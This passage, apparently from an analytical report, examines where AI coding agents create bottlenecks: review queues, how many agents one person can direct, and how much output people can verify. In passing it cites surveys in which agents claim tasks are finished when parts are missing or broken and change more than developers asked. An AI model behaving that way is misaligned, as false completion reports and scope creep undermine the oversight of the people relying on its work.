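The new estimate for finished issues is slightly above the range of plausible values in the August version. Agents may have improved, or companies may have needed time to adapt. Either way, a claim that AI agents do not increase finished work would have been out of date within months. But the gap between code and finished work is still large. Bigger tasks did not seem to explain the gap in the August version. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue should take and found no sign that issues had grown. They also found no significant change in employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in companies' total staff.

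Much of the extra code was waiting for review. Woodruff reports that the time from submitting a pull request to getting approval rose by 56%. Changes waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review took 59% longer. Reviewers wrote 39% more comments per change. Although 79% of the companies had AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. With 36% more pull requests, each taking 56% longer, a company would have about 2.1 times as many awaiting approval on average.

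Companies responded by moving people's time into review. Woodruff cites Chen and Stratton's estimates that labour fell 23% for coding and rose 43% for review. If the total stayed the same, review grew from about a third of the two combined to about half. But if every review had taken 59% more work, then with 36% more pull requests, review labour would have risen 115%. Part of the longer "active" review is therefore probably also waiting, for example while an author responds to a comment.

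In a note on an early version of the study, Jellyfish offers other reasons why finished work might lag behind. Engineers may use the time they save for testing or cleaning up old code, companies may keep agents away from their most important projects, and it may be too early to see results. None of these would by itself make changes wait longer for a reviewer, but they could exist alongside a review bottleneck.

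Chen and Stratton also simulated the years up to 2031. As Woodruff describes the results, software output rises by 58% and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does. The difference shows how much output could gain from faster review. It is not separate evidence that review is the bottleneck, because the model assumes that code has to pass through review, so slow review is bound to hold back output.

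### Whether longer reviews are waste or protection

Companies would gain little from faster reviews that let more mistakes through, and the evidence so far suggests that reviewers are doing useful work. Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision after companies adopted agents. In the November version of their paper, bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Days before reading the paper, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the large volume of code by approving it without much thought. He withdrew that claim and now describes the slow reviews as a safeguard that works under heavy load.

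He still cautions that companies that pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures. One engineer told Chen and Stratton about outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began to require a senior engineer's approval.

NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear, it just changed its address* also gives some evidence of weaker checking elsewhere. It cites Faros data on 22,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 31% more pull requests without any human review. But if those teams' total pull requests also grew by about a third, as in the Harvard data, the share that nobody reviewed would hardly have changed.

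Time spent waiting for review should be considered separately from time spent reading, because a reviewer who reads a change for longer may find more mistakes, but nobody finds any while it waits in a queue. Adding reviewers could shorten the wait without making the checks less strict. Suitable reviewers may be hard to find, though, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews in Woodruff's summary, and newcomers take time to learn it.

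Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that teams create much of the reviewing burden themselves by submitting large changes with poor explanations. He cites a 2016 Microsoft survey of 911 developers, in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted. He also points out that reviews teach junior engineers and spread knowledge of the code. A company that counts only the mistakes its reviewers find will therefore underestimate what it loses by cutting reviews.

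### Why the longest queue may not be the bottleneck

Meta has a similar backlog. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change a person merged contained 106% more lines than a year earlier, and that each developer submitted 51% more changes a month. Together these figures suggest that each developer produced about three times as much code. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting.

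Adams and colleagues cite this backlog as their reason for building a system to approve low-risk changes automatically, so they had an interest in showing that the backlog was serious. The number of waiting changes also means little without the rate of review. By Little's law, 4,000 waiting changes imply an average wait of two days if a group reviews 2,000 a day, but forty days if it reviews 100.

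A long queue shows only that a stage is slower than the one before it, and a later stage may be slower still. One example is the city with the lead pipes over the 300 working days after agents cut drafting from thirty days to three.

| Step | Days per batch | Batches the step can finish | Growth of the queue before it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 3 | 100 | – |
| Choose | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Check | 15 | 20 | 10 |
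| Win acceptance | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Act | 30 | 10 | 10 |

The bottleneck is digging, although its queue is only ten and by far the longest queue is in front of the officials who choose between options. If those officials worked twice as fast, the drafts would only pile up in front of the people who check them, and the city would still replace ten batches of pipes. In a simple chain like this one, the slowest step is the last one with a growing queue, because every step after it receives less work than it can handle.

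In software, then, growing review queues are good evidence that review is slower than coding, but weaker evidence that it is the slowest stage. Testing or publishing could be slower, and the flat use of new apps suggests that the audience is the limit for some products. Software teams also differ from the city because the same people often write and review code. Their review queue may grow simply because they spend too much of the day on new code, in which case spending more of it on review would shorten the queue. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer similarly recommends moving resources to the end of the process, including merging, releasing and maintaining software.

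### How to measure the stages of other work

The same approach works wherever people can count what enters and leaves each stage:

1. List the stages and choose something to count at each one. The last count should be as close as possible to the purpose of the work. For the city, that is homes with lead-free water. Avoid units that AI can easily inflate, such as lines of code or pages of analysis.
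2. For each stage, record how many items arrive, how many leave and how many go back for changes. Record waiting time separately from working time. Start several months before AI arrives if possible, and leave out the first weeks afterwards, when people are still experimenting.
3. Follow the same teams throughout and use the same kind of average. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites figures from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests on new code. Activity rose by 59% overall, while the median team's activity on main code fell by 7%. NetForemost describes the 59% as an average, so a few very busy teams could account for part of that gap.
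4. Compare the results with teams that have not started using AI yet. If there are not enough tools for everyone at first, drawing lots for them gives a fairer comparison than letting the keenest teams go first.
5. Look for the last stage with a growing queue. Check whether its workers are also responsible for an earlier stage, and whether the items in the queue are worth finishing at all.
6. Give that stage more capacity in some of the teams for a few weeks, and count final results and serious mistakes. If the results improve and mistakes do not increase, the stage was a bottleneck. If the queue shrinks but the results stay the same, look further along the chain, including among the people who are supposed to use the product.

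## Directing AI agents: how much work one person can set and steer

Someone has to tell the agents what to do before there is any code or plan to review. This also takes time, often from the same people who review the work. How many agents one person can direct depends mainly on how long the agents can work alone and how much attention they need when they stop.

### What directing an agent involves

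In the city that is replacing its lead pipes, officials start by choosing a goal, such as protecting as many children as possible rather than replacing as many pipes as possible. Then they specify it by telling the agent the budget, which records to trust and what counts as finished. While the agent works, they answer its questions, for instance about a house whose two records disagree. If the agent starts planning around the cheapest streets instead of the ones where most children live, they correct it.

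People make most of the decisions about what to do and leave most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI classifier listed the decisions in each session and who made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These are counts, so they don't show how much each decision mattered.

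When people spend less time specifying a task, they can end up spending more time correcting the agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky command. Better instructions would probably prevent some of these corrections, but people also find out what they want by seeing something they don't want. Of the developers surveyed, 38% said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task.

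An agent can reduce corrections by asking questions, but answering them also takes attention. Suppose a question takes a person six minutes, including the time to refocus, and repairing a wrong guess takes twenty. Asking then saves attention only if the agent has more than a 30% chance of guessing wrong. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) looked for this kind of calculation in the public documentation of coding agents and found no deployed agent that meaningfully measures the burden of an interruption.

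### Fan-out: an estimate from research on robots

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem two decades ago, when they wanted one person to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once the *fan-out*, and estimated it as

fan-out = (N + I) / I.

N is the "neglect time", or how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. I is the time the operator needs to get it going again. If an AI agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out is (20 + 4)/4 = 6. The person spends 4 minutes on each of six agents and gets back to the first just as it stops.

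Having more than six agents would not help. With ten, each agent would work for 20 minutes and then wait 16 minutes for its turn, and the person would still start fifteen pieces of work an hour.

The four minutes have to cover more than typing an instruction. In Olsen and Goodrich's account, a person has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and express that plan in a form the robot can use. They thought understanding the situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable robots become. If each switch to another agent adds two minutes of this work, a visit takes six minutes and the fan-out falls to 26/6, or about 4.

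Both numbers assume that agents stop only when the person is free to attend to them. In a standard queueing model where working times and visit lengths vary randomly around their averages, six agents with four-minute visits get about as much done as five agents that never wait. Workload also limits the number of agents. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would mean about four agents instead of six, or three once switching is included.

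Cummings and Mitchell also tested how much waiting matters. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited when the operator was busy or had not noticed that they needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When the researchers included waiting in the formula, the predicted fan-out for the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop, 36%, was for software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

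A coding agent can send an alert when it stops, which should prevent some of this waiting. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 16 people guide a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. Without alerts, people took longer to notice that the robot had stopped if it could plan its own path. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference. But an alert works only when the agent can detect that something is wrong. An agent that has misunderstood its task keeps working, and misunderstood tasks were the most common reason Wu's developers stepped in.

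Fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage at once, also depends on how long that person believes an agent can work alone. For example, someone who checks every ten minutes on an agent that can work alone for 20 minutes lowers their fan-out from 6 to 3.5. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) finds that fan-out falls further below its potential as the gap between this belief and the robot's real ability grows. The two most common older models ignore the gap, and both overestimated fan-out.

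People can also do better than the formula predicts by changing how they manage. In another experiment, Goodrich and colleagues gave people three robots that needed more attention than a person could give. Many stopped guiding each robot to its own goal and instead spread the robots out, then used whichever was closest to a new goal. Someone with too many agents could similarly give one agent a large job and let it direct the others, although if that agent misunderstood the job, all of them would be affected.

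A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done, because fan-out measures only how many agents a person can direct. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, which in turn raises fan-out. Conversely, if an agent that needs four minutes of attention for each 20-minute piece of work becomes twice as fast, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5, but the person still gets fifteen pieces an hour. To get more done, the person has to assign bigger pieces or spend less attention on each one. Careful instructions that lengthen a visit from four minutes to ten increase output only if the agent then does more than 2.5 times as much work per visit.

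### The knowledge hierarchy: an estimate from economics

Fan-out assumes that every piece of work ends with a visit from a person. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled a different arrangement, the knowledge hierarchy, in which workers solve routine problems themselves and take only the hard ones to someone who knows more. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, apply the model to AI. The number of workers that one helper can support, called the span, is

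span = 1 / (h(1 − z)).

z is the share of problems that a worker solves unaided, and h is the time a helper spends on each question divided by the time a worker spends on each problem. If a task takes an agent 20 minutes and a question takes a person 4 minutes, h is 0.2. If the agent solves 90% of its tasks alone, the span is 1/(0.2 × 0.1) = 50. At 99%, the span is 500, because the agent asks a tenth as many questions.

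These spans are far higher than a fan-out of 6, but they depend on the agent recognising every problem it can't solve, and real agents often don't. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got output that was plausible but wrong. The last column of this table shows the span if a person also spends two minutes looking at each task's result.

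| Share of tasks solved unaided | Span if the person only answers questions | Span with a two-minute look at each result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 50 | 8.3 |
| 99% | 500 | 9.8 |

With even this brief look, going from 90% to 99% adds only one or two agents instead of 450. (The top row gives 5 where the fan-out formula gives 6 because the span formula leaves out the time an agent spends being helped.)

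The model also assumes that the helper knows everything the worker knows and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption, since an AI system may know more about programming while the person knows more about the customers. The person may then be unable to answer some of the agent's questions, but together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. Some of the time people spend talking to agents is therefore valuable, and an organisation that tries to minimise it may lose those solutions.

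Ide and Talamàs note that their model does not explain where the problems come from. Five hundred agents with 20-minute tasks would need 1,500 new tasks an hour. If it takes two minutes to choose and specify a task, one person can keep only ten agents busy, even if they never ask a question.

### When AI capacity is the limit, and when good problems are

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, extends the model to an economy that may have more AI capacity than problems to assign to it. He identifies three cases:

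- If there are more assignable problems than the available compute can handle, AI capacity is the limit and compute has a high price. People still earn money, because every problem they solve saves compute.
- If there is more compute than problems and AI can work alone, some compute stands idle and its price falls to zero. The income goes to whoever controls the problems, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs.
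- If there is more compute than problems but every task still needs a person, human time is the limit and the income goes to workers.

Garicano illustrates the third case with radiology. By 2017, AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks, but demand and pay for radiologists are now at record highs. Real scans vary more than the benchmarks do, and somebody has to be liable for mistakes, so hospitals keep a person involved.

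The supply of problems can also grow. Garicano uses "packaging cost" to mean the cost of turning a messy need into a task that AI can attempt, which includes specifying the job, providing the data, verifying the result and making it safe to pay for. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of such problems, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If packaging costs $30, firms will pay up to $50 for the compute in each attempt and will keep creating tasks until they have used up the spare compute. If packaging costs $90, they will stop creating tasks and compute will stand idle. In the city, thousands of streets need a plan, but the agents can't start on a street whose pipe records are still on paper.

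This argument is weak because it assumes that packaging a task costs the same however many tasks people create. Packaging takes the time of people who understand the need, and their wages would probably rise as more firms wanted them. Human direction would then become the limit again, even if AI could complete assigned tasks alone. AI could also lower the cost of packaging, for instance by interviewing customers and drafting specifications. Garicano identifies what to measure, but he has no data on packaging costs and so can't establish which case applies today.

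### How people direct agents today

People who use coding agents face both kinds of limit. At Anthropic, as an earlier section described, agents in interactive sessions spend most of their time waiting for people. But AI capacity or its price still constrains many of the developers in Wu's survey. Of those developers, 39% often hit a usage limit before finishing a task, and only 9% said that cost and limits do not affect how they use agents.

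Most people direct only one agent at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, in one week of June 2026.

| Users of Codex | Never ran two agents at once | 
| --- | --- |
| People with personal accounts | 63.9% |
| People with business accounts | 67.4% |
| OpenAI's own staff | 10.7% |

At OpenAI, 28.6% of staff ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. Any overlap of more than 30 seconds counted, so some may have done so only briefly. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on the day that Johnston and colleagues examined. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work a day, roughly equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

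Some people may run only one agent because they have no second task to assign, and others because they don't want to pay for another, so these figures do not show that most people are unable to direct more than one. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well, so they are a better guide to what people can manage, though probably not to what workers in an average office can.

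Practitioners report similar numbers. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) puts the number of parallel agents whose code most people can properly review at "a low single digit". Danjou, a chief executive, writes in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck* that he runs five to twenty agents on a busy day but copes well with only about six. He can leave long mechanical jobs alone for hours, but design work needs a decision from him every couple of minutes. Both find that it takes less effort to let several agents finish and then review their work in one sitting.

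People rarely stop an agent while it is working. In the real coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it. But they pushed back on the result after about 46% of prompts. If every pushback counted as a problem the agent failed to solve, the span in the earlier example would be about 11 instead of 50. This estimate is crude because some pushback is only a change of mind.

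A low interruption rate does not necessarily mean that the agent is doing well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in another Anthropic study, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns as people gained experience with Claude Code. More experienced users also auto-approved actions more often. They seem to replace step-by-step approval with watching for trouble.

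Approving each step appears to be a poor use of attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so reviewing plans changes much more of what the agent does. A rare refusal can still prevent serious damage, however, and Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

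People who know their subject get more work from each instruction. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a typical novice prompt led to about 5 actions by the agent, and a typical expert prompt led to about 12. Much of this difference comes from experts doing different work or using different models. When Anthropic controlled for such factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% more actions, or about 41% in total. Claude rated the users' expertise from the transcripts, so the ratings may partly reflect how smoothly a session went.

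A team can estimate its own ratio of agent work to attention from its records. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) measures attention by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. Eighteen windows equal about three hours of attention, so if the agents worked for twelve hours in total, each hour of attention produced four hours of agent work. The method misses time spent reading without typing, and it counts a one-word reply as ten minutes. Olsen and Goodrich suggest a more direct test: adding agents one at a time until the results stop improving.

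### Two large rewrites with little direction

In 2026, two large software projects needed few people for their size. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), one engineer did most of that work, with a team supporting him. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

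In the Bun project, the agents got through almost 49,000 lines of the old code a day. Someone reading for twelve hours a day would have to read more than one line a second to keep up, so the supervising engineer can't have directed the work line by line.

That was possible because an existing program supplies most of the specification. An agent that doesn't know what should happen when a file is missing can read the old code or run the old program. It can also give both versions the same input and compare the results. The agent can therefore find answers to most of the questions it would otherwise ask a person, so z is close to 1. In Garicano's terms, little packaging remained to be done because engineers had already done most of it over the years they spent writing the original.

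People still had to decide that a rewrite was worth doing, and a rewrite raises new questions, such as which old bugs to keep because users rely on them. But a new product requires many more decisions, because there is no old program to consult. The two projects show that one person can direct an enormous amount of well-specified work, though open-ended goals may need more direction.

### Whether agents will take over the judgment too

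Agents may need people mainly for open-ended decisions, but it is unclear whether that will last. In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued that AI lowers the price of prediction and makes human judgment, meaning working out how much each possible outcome is worth, more valuable. In their newer model, which Garicano summarises, abundant AI displaces routine workers and people move to problems at the frontier of knowledge.

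Christian Catalini and his co-authors expect agents to take over much of this judgment too, leaving people mainly to verify the results. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a faster change. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives its authors' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a system would have to choose good research directions as well as carry out experiments.

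The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is good evidence that agents do useful research work, but weaker evidence that they can choose what to research, because research would also speed up if people picked the experiments and agents ran them faster. METR's November 2026 tests of models' judgment, described earlier, suggest that people were still better at such choices. The evidence therefore suggests that human judgment complements AI today, but it doesn't show that it still will in 2028.

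Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two abilities. Choosing a research direction is largely forecasting which project will succeed, and AI could learn to do this better than people by training on the outcomes of past projects. Deciding what success is worth, such as whether a safer battery matters more than a cheaper one, depends on what people want. AI can help predict what they would choose, but better predictions would not by themselves give it the authority to decide for them.

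If human judgment complements AI, an extra hour of human direction should add more to the result as agents improve, and if agents are absorbing judgment, it should add less. A company could test this by randomly assigning ten minutes or two hours of an experienced person's direction to similar projects, and repeating the experiment with each new generation of models. A growing difference in results between the two groups would support Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, and a shrinking one would support Catalini and the AI Futures Project.

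Rejected plans could provide evidence that is easier to collect. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, but nobody knows how often they are right to do so. Where mistakes would be harmless, a team could carry out a random sample of its rejected plans alongside the corrected versions, then have the results judged by people who don't know which plan produced which result.

To test whether people still help choose research directions, a laboratory could collect lists of projects from experienced researchers, from an AI system, and from researchers and AI working together. It would draw projects at random from all three lists and give them to the same agents with the same amount of compute. If the joint list did best, people would still be contributing something, even if the AI's own list beat the researchers' list. Important research can take years to show its value, and by then the models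 that chose the projects would be long out of date. Short projects would give faster answers, but AI is likely to do best on those because it can learn from their results sooner.

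## Human checking: how much output people can verify

Somebody usually has to check an agent's finished work before other people rely on it. An organisation has enough reviewers only if the number of items that arrive in a week, multiplied by the time a proper check takes, does not exceed the time reviewers have that week.

Suppose three engineers each have 20 hours a week to check plans, and a proper check takes two hours. If 25 plans arrive in a week, the engineers need 50 of their 60 hours. If agents double the number of plans to 50, the engineers need 100 hours. They can then leave 20 plans unchecked or cut each check to 72 minutes.

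Plans resubmitted after corrections also add to the checking workload. If the engineers reject 30% of the plans they check, including resubmitted ones, each plan needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, checks on average. The original 25 plans then take 71 hours, so the engineers fail the test even without extra plans.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies this test to patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A company that runs its own agents has an easier problem, because it can stop giving the agents work when its reviewers fall behind.

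### Why reviews slow down before reviewers run out of time

A reviewer who can keep up with the average number of items arriving each day can still have a long queue. If one person can review 10 items a day and a items arrive per day, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(10 − a) days.

| Items arriving per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of items waiting or under review |
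| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 80% | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 8 items a day to 9.5 means the reviewer checks 19% more items, but each takes four times as long to get through review. At 10 a day, the reviewer is still idle in some quiet hours and never has spare time later to make up for them.

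The formula assumes that items arrive at random, that most reviews are short but a few are very long, that one person handles items in order of arrival, and that these averages stay the same for a long time. If every review took equally long, the two days would fall to about one. If items also arrived at perfectly even intervals, none would wait unless more than 10 arrived per day. Agents that all finish overnight make the wait longer, because the reviewer finds a pile every morning.

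### How much of the output people and machines can check

When people can't check everything, some output goes out unchecked. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share that people and machines can still check:

share checked = min{1, m + (1 − m)·V/(κG)}.

G is the number of outputs, κ (kappa) is the human time needed to check each one, and V is the human time available, so V/(κG) is the fraction of the human checking that people have time for. m is the share of checking that machines can do, however much output there is. The "min" caps the result at 100%.

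In Gan's example, machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of outputs doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.4. If machines could do all the checking, the share would stay at 1.

The 0.6 means that 60% of outputs are fully checked, but this holds only if machines can fully check a fifth of all outputs without human help. If every output needs both an automated test and a human reading, only half receive both, and that share falls to a quarter when the volume doubles.

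### A model in which checking limits the economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification will limit the whole economy as agents become cheap. Their model works as follows:

1. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as compute and recorded knowledge grow. Firms give a task to an agent when that costs less than a person's wage.
2. Each task also has a cost to verify, equal to the checker's wage × the feedback delay ÷ the checker's experience. The feedback delay is the time until the world shows whether the work was right. It might be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running, and years for an investment in a new company.
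3. People can afford to verify a task if this cost is below a verification budget, which depends on how much the task is worth and who pays for mistakes.
4. The verifiable share is the share of all tasks that are both cheap enough to automate and cheap enough to verify.
5. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably.

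Suppose there are ten equally important tasks. Agents can do six of them affordably, people can afford to verify five, and four tasks are in both groups. The verifiable share is 40%, and the measurability gap is 10% (60% minus 50%). But two of the six tasks that agents do, or 20% of all tasks, go unverified. The gap understates the unverified share because it also subtracts the one task that people can verify but agents can't do. If agents become able to do all ten tasks, the verifiable share rises to 50%, and the gap and the unverified share are both 50%.

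Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to grow for another reason. People learn to check work partly by doing routine work themselves, and agents are taking over that work. In the simplest version of the model,

yearly change in experience = routine work + simulated practice − d × experience,

where d is the fraction of experience that people lose each year as they forget or retire. Experience settles at (routine work + simulated practice)/d. If agents take over half the routine work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves, so verification costs twice as much at the same wage. Any task that used more than half of its verification budget then becomes too expensive to verify.

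The experts who remain also help automate their own work, because their corrections become training data. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend far more practice on simulated cases. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests that AI could give people years of such experience in months. If so, the loss of junior work would matter much less, but the summary gives no evidence of how well people trained this way can check real work.

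### How well the model's assumptions hold up

Catalini and colleagues don't fit their model to data, so it can't show how large the gap is today or how fast it is growing. Much of the widening follows from how they set up the two costs. More compute directly lowers the cost of automation, while the cost of verification falls only if checkers become more experienced or cheaper, or if feedback arrives sooner.

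It is also odd that Catalini and colleagues multiply the whole feedback delay by the checker's wage. They argue that the checker remains responsible until the result is known, but the checker can do other work in the meantime. A short delay also doesn't always mean a low checking cost, since a program may run immediately but take days to read.

The cost of checking and the cost of discovering mistakes late would be clearer if calculated separately. Suppose an engineer in the city with the lead pipes spends three hours checking the plan for a new connection, which costs $180 at $60 an hour. If there is a 1% chance of a mistake that does $10,000 of damage a year and takes two years to show, the delay adds an expected $200. The city might reduce the cost of checking by making plans easier to read, and the cost of delay by testing the water every six months.

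The model also ties verification to human time partly by definition. Once a computer can carry out a check, such as a test that a program passes or fails, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution rather than verification. The remaining checks are human by definition, but they could be a large or a small part of the work. How much checking computers can take over is covered in the next section.

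Catalini and colleagues' production function puts no cap on the value of agents' work, although they write that verification capacity strictly caps it. The function combines human oversight with measurable work, including the work of verified agents, at an elasticity of substitution of 1, which is high enough that output has no ceiling. As long as people can verify a fixed share of tasks, adding agents to those tasks keeps raising output.

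In the model, unchecked work wastes resources in proportion to the number of agents, while output grows more slowly, so the waste eventually exceeds the gain. This happens sooner if unchecked work does more damage, and firms can delay it by not using agents for tasks they can't check.

### More papers and more reviewers at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. It is the one place Gan found that records both how much is produced and how much is checked. ICLR reviewed 1,565 papers in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews per paper rose from 3.0 to 3.9 by 2021 and has stayed at about four since.

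Since 2025, the machine learning conference ICLR has required every submission to have an author who is registered as a reviewer. This has partly kept reviewing capacity in line with submissions. Other organisations could copy the rule, because it adds reviewers as the work to be checked grows, but it can't guarantee that the new reviewers are as good as the old ones.

Reviewers show some signs of strain. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 425 in 2024, and was 439 in 2026, though shorter reviews may be just as good. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.77 in 2019 to 3.62 in 2026. But most of that fall had happened by the 2023 conference, too early for ChatGPT to be the main cause.

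The number of reviews per paper has held steady at four, but people may be writing fewer of them. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. If that is right, each paper received only about three reviews from people, roughly as many as in 2019.

Gan also compared submissions that rest on mathematical proofs (about 12%), which a reader has to judge, with those that rest on benchmark results (about 52%), which somebody could in principle check by rerunning the code. If machine checking were relieving reviewers, the link between a paper's scores and its later citations should have weakened less for benchmark papers, but it weakened about equally for both kinds. This fits Gan's formula, because ICLR's reviewers read both kinds without rerunning any code, so m is close to zero for both. However, the weakening is poor evidence that reviews got worse,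 since recent papers have had little time to collect citations.

### Whether junior workers are losing their training

If agents are taking over the work that trains future checkers, fewer young people should find jobs in occupations that mostly involve producing things, such as drafting or coding. Gan compared workers aged 22 to 30 with older workers in US survey data for 2019 to 2025 and found that the younger group's employment in those occupations did not fall relative to the older group's. The test could have detected an effect of about 0.8 percentage points, but it covered only people who were working or looking for work, and it did not measure hiring.

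Studies of hiring have found different results. Gan cites résumé data from about 65 million US workers, in which junior employment at firms recruiting people to integrate generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms. The decline came mostly from these firms hiring fewer juniors, not from laying more of them off. But he also cites a study in which AI's apparent effect on hiring shrank sharply once the researchers accounted for remote work.

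Nobody has yet been able to test whether having fewer juniors today will mean fewer senior reviewers later, because the effect would appear only after the years those juniors would have spent gaining experience. In Gan's illustration, where 3.3% of senior staff leave each year, it would take 21 years once the decline began for half of it to happen. The number of senior staff might also fall for other reasons, so stronger evidence would be that senior people who did little routine work early in their careers miss more errors than equally senior people who did a lot.

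### What reviewers do when they have less time

The best evidence that rushed checks are worse comes from US patent examiners, who spend an average of 19 hours on each application. With each promotion, the patent office cuts the time it allows them per application by 10% to 15%, and examiners at the top level get about half as long as those at the bottom.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Because the study compares each examiner's work before and after promotion, permanent differences between lenient and strict examiners can't explain the result. But a promotion may change other things besides the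 time limit, such as how closely a supervisor watches, and these could explain some of the effect.

Whether rushed reviewers approve too much or reject too much depends on the rules. As Frakes and Wasserman explain elsewhere, patent examiners must presume that an application meets the legal requirements, so they need to find a reason to reject it. Examiners with less time to search find fewer reasons, and so approve more bad applications. If applicants had to prove that their invention was new, rushed examiners might reject too many good ones. An organisation that is short of reviewers can choose which mistake to risk. For an agent's request to delete customer records, the better rule is probably to refuse unless somebody has checked it.

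Reviewers also check less carefully when AI output is usually right. Naito cites research showing that people are especially likely to miss rare errors, that trust in AI is a major reason people over-rely on it, and that explanations of the output have often failed to help. Labelling text as AI-generated is not an easy solution either. In experiments that Naito cites, people rated the same text as less accurate when it had this label, whether or not it was true, so the label didn't help them tell true statements from false ones.

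Better AI can therefore lead to more missed errors, as in this invented example.

| | Earlier AI | Better AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs per month | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of outputs with an error | 5% | 1% |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 45 | 28 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 12 |

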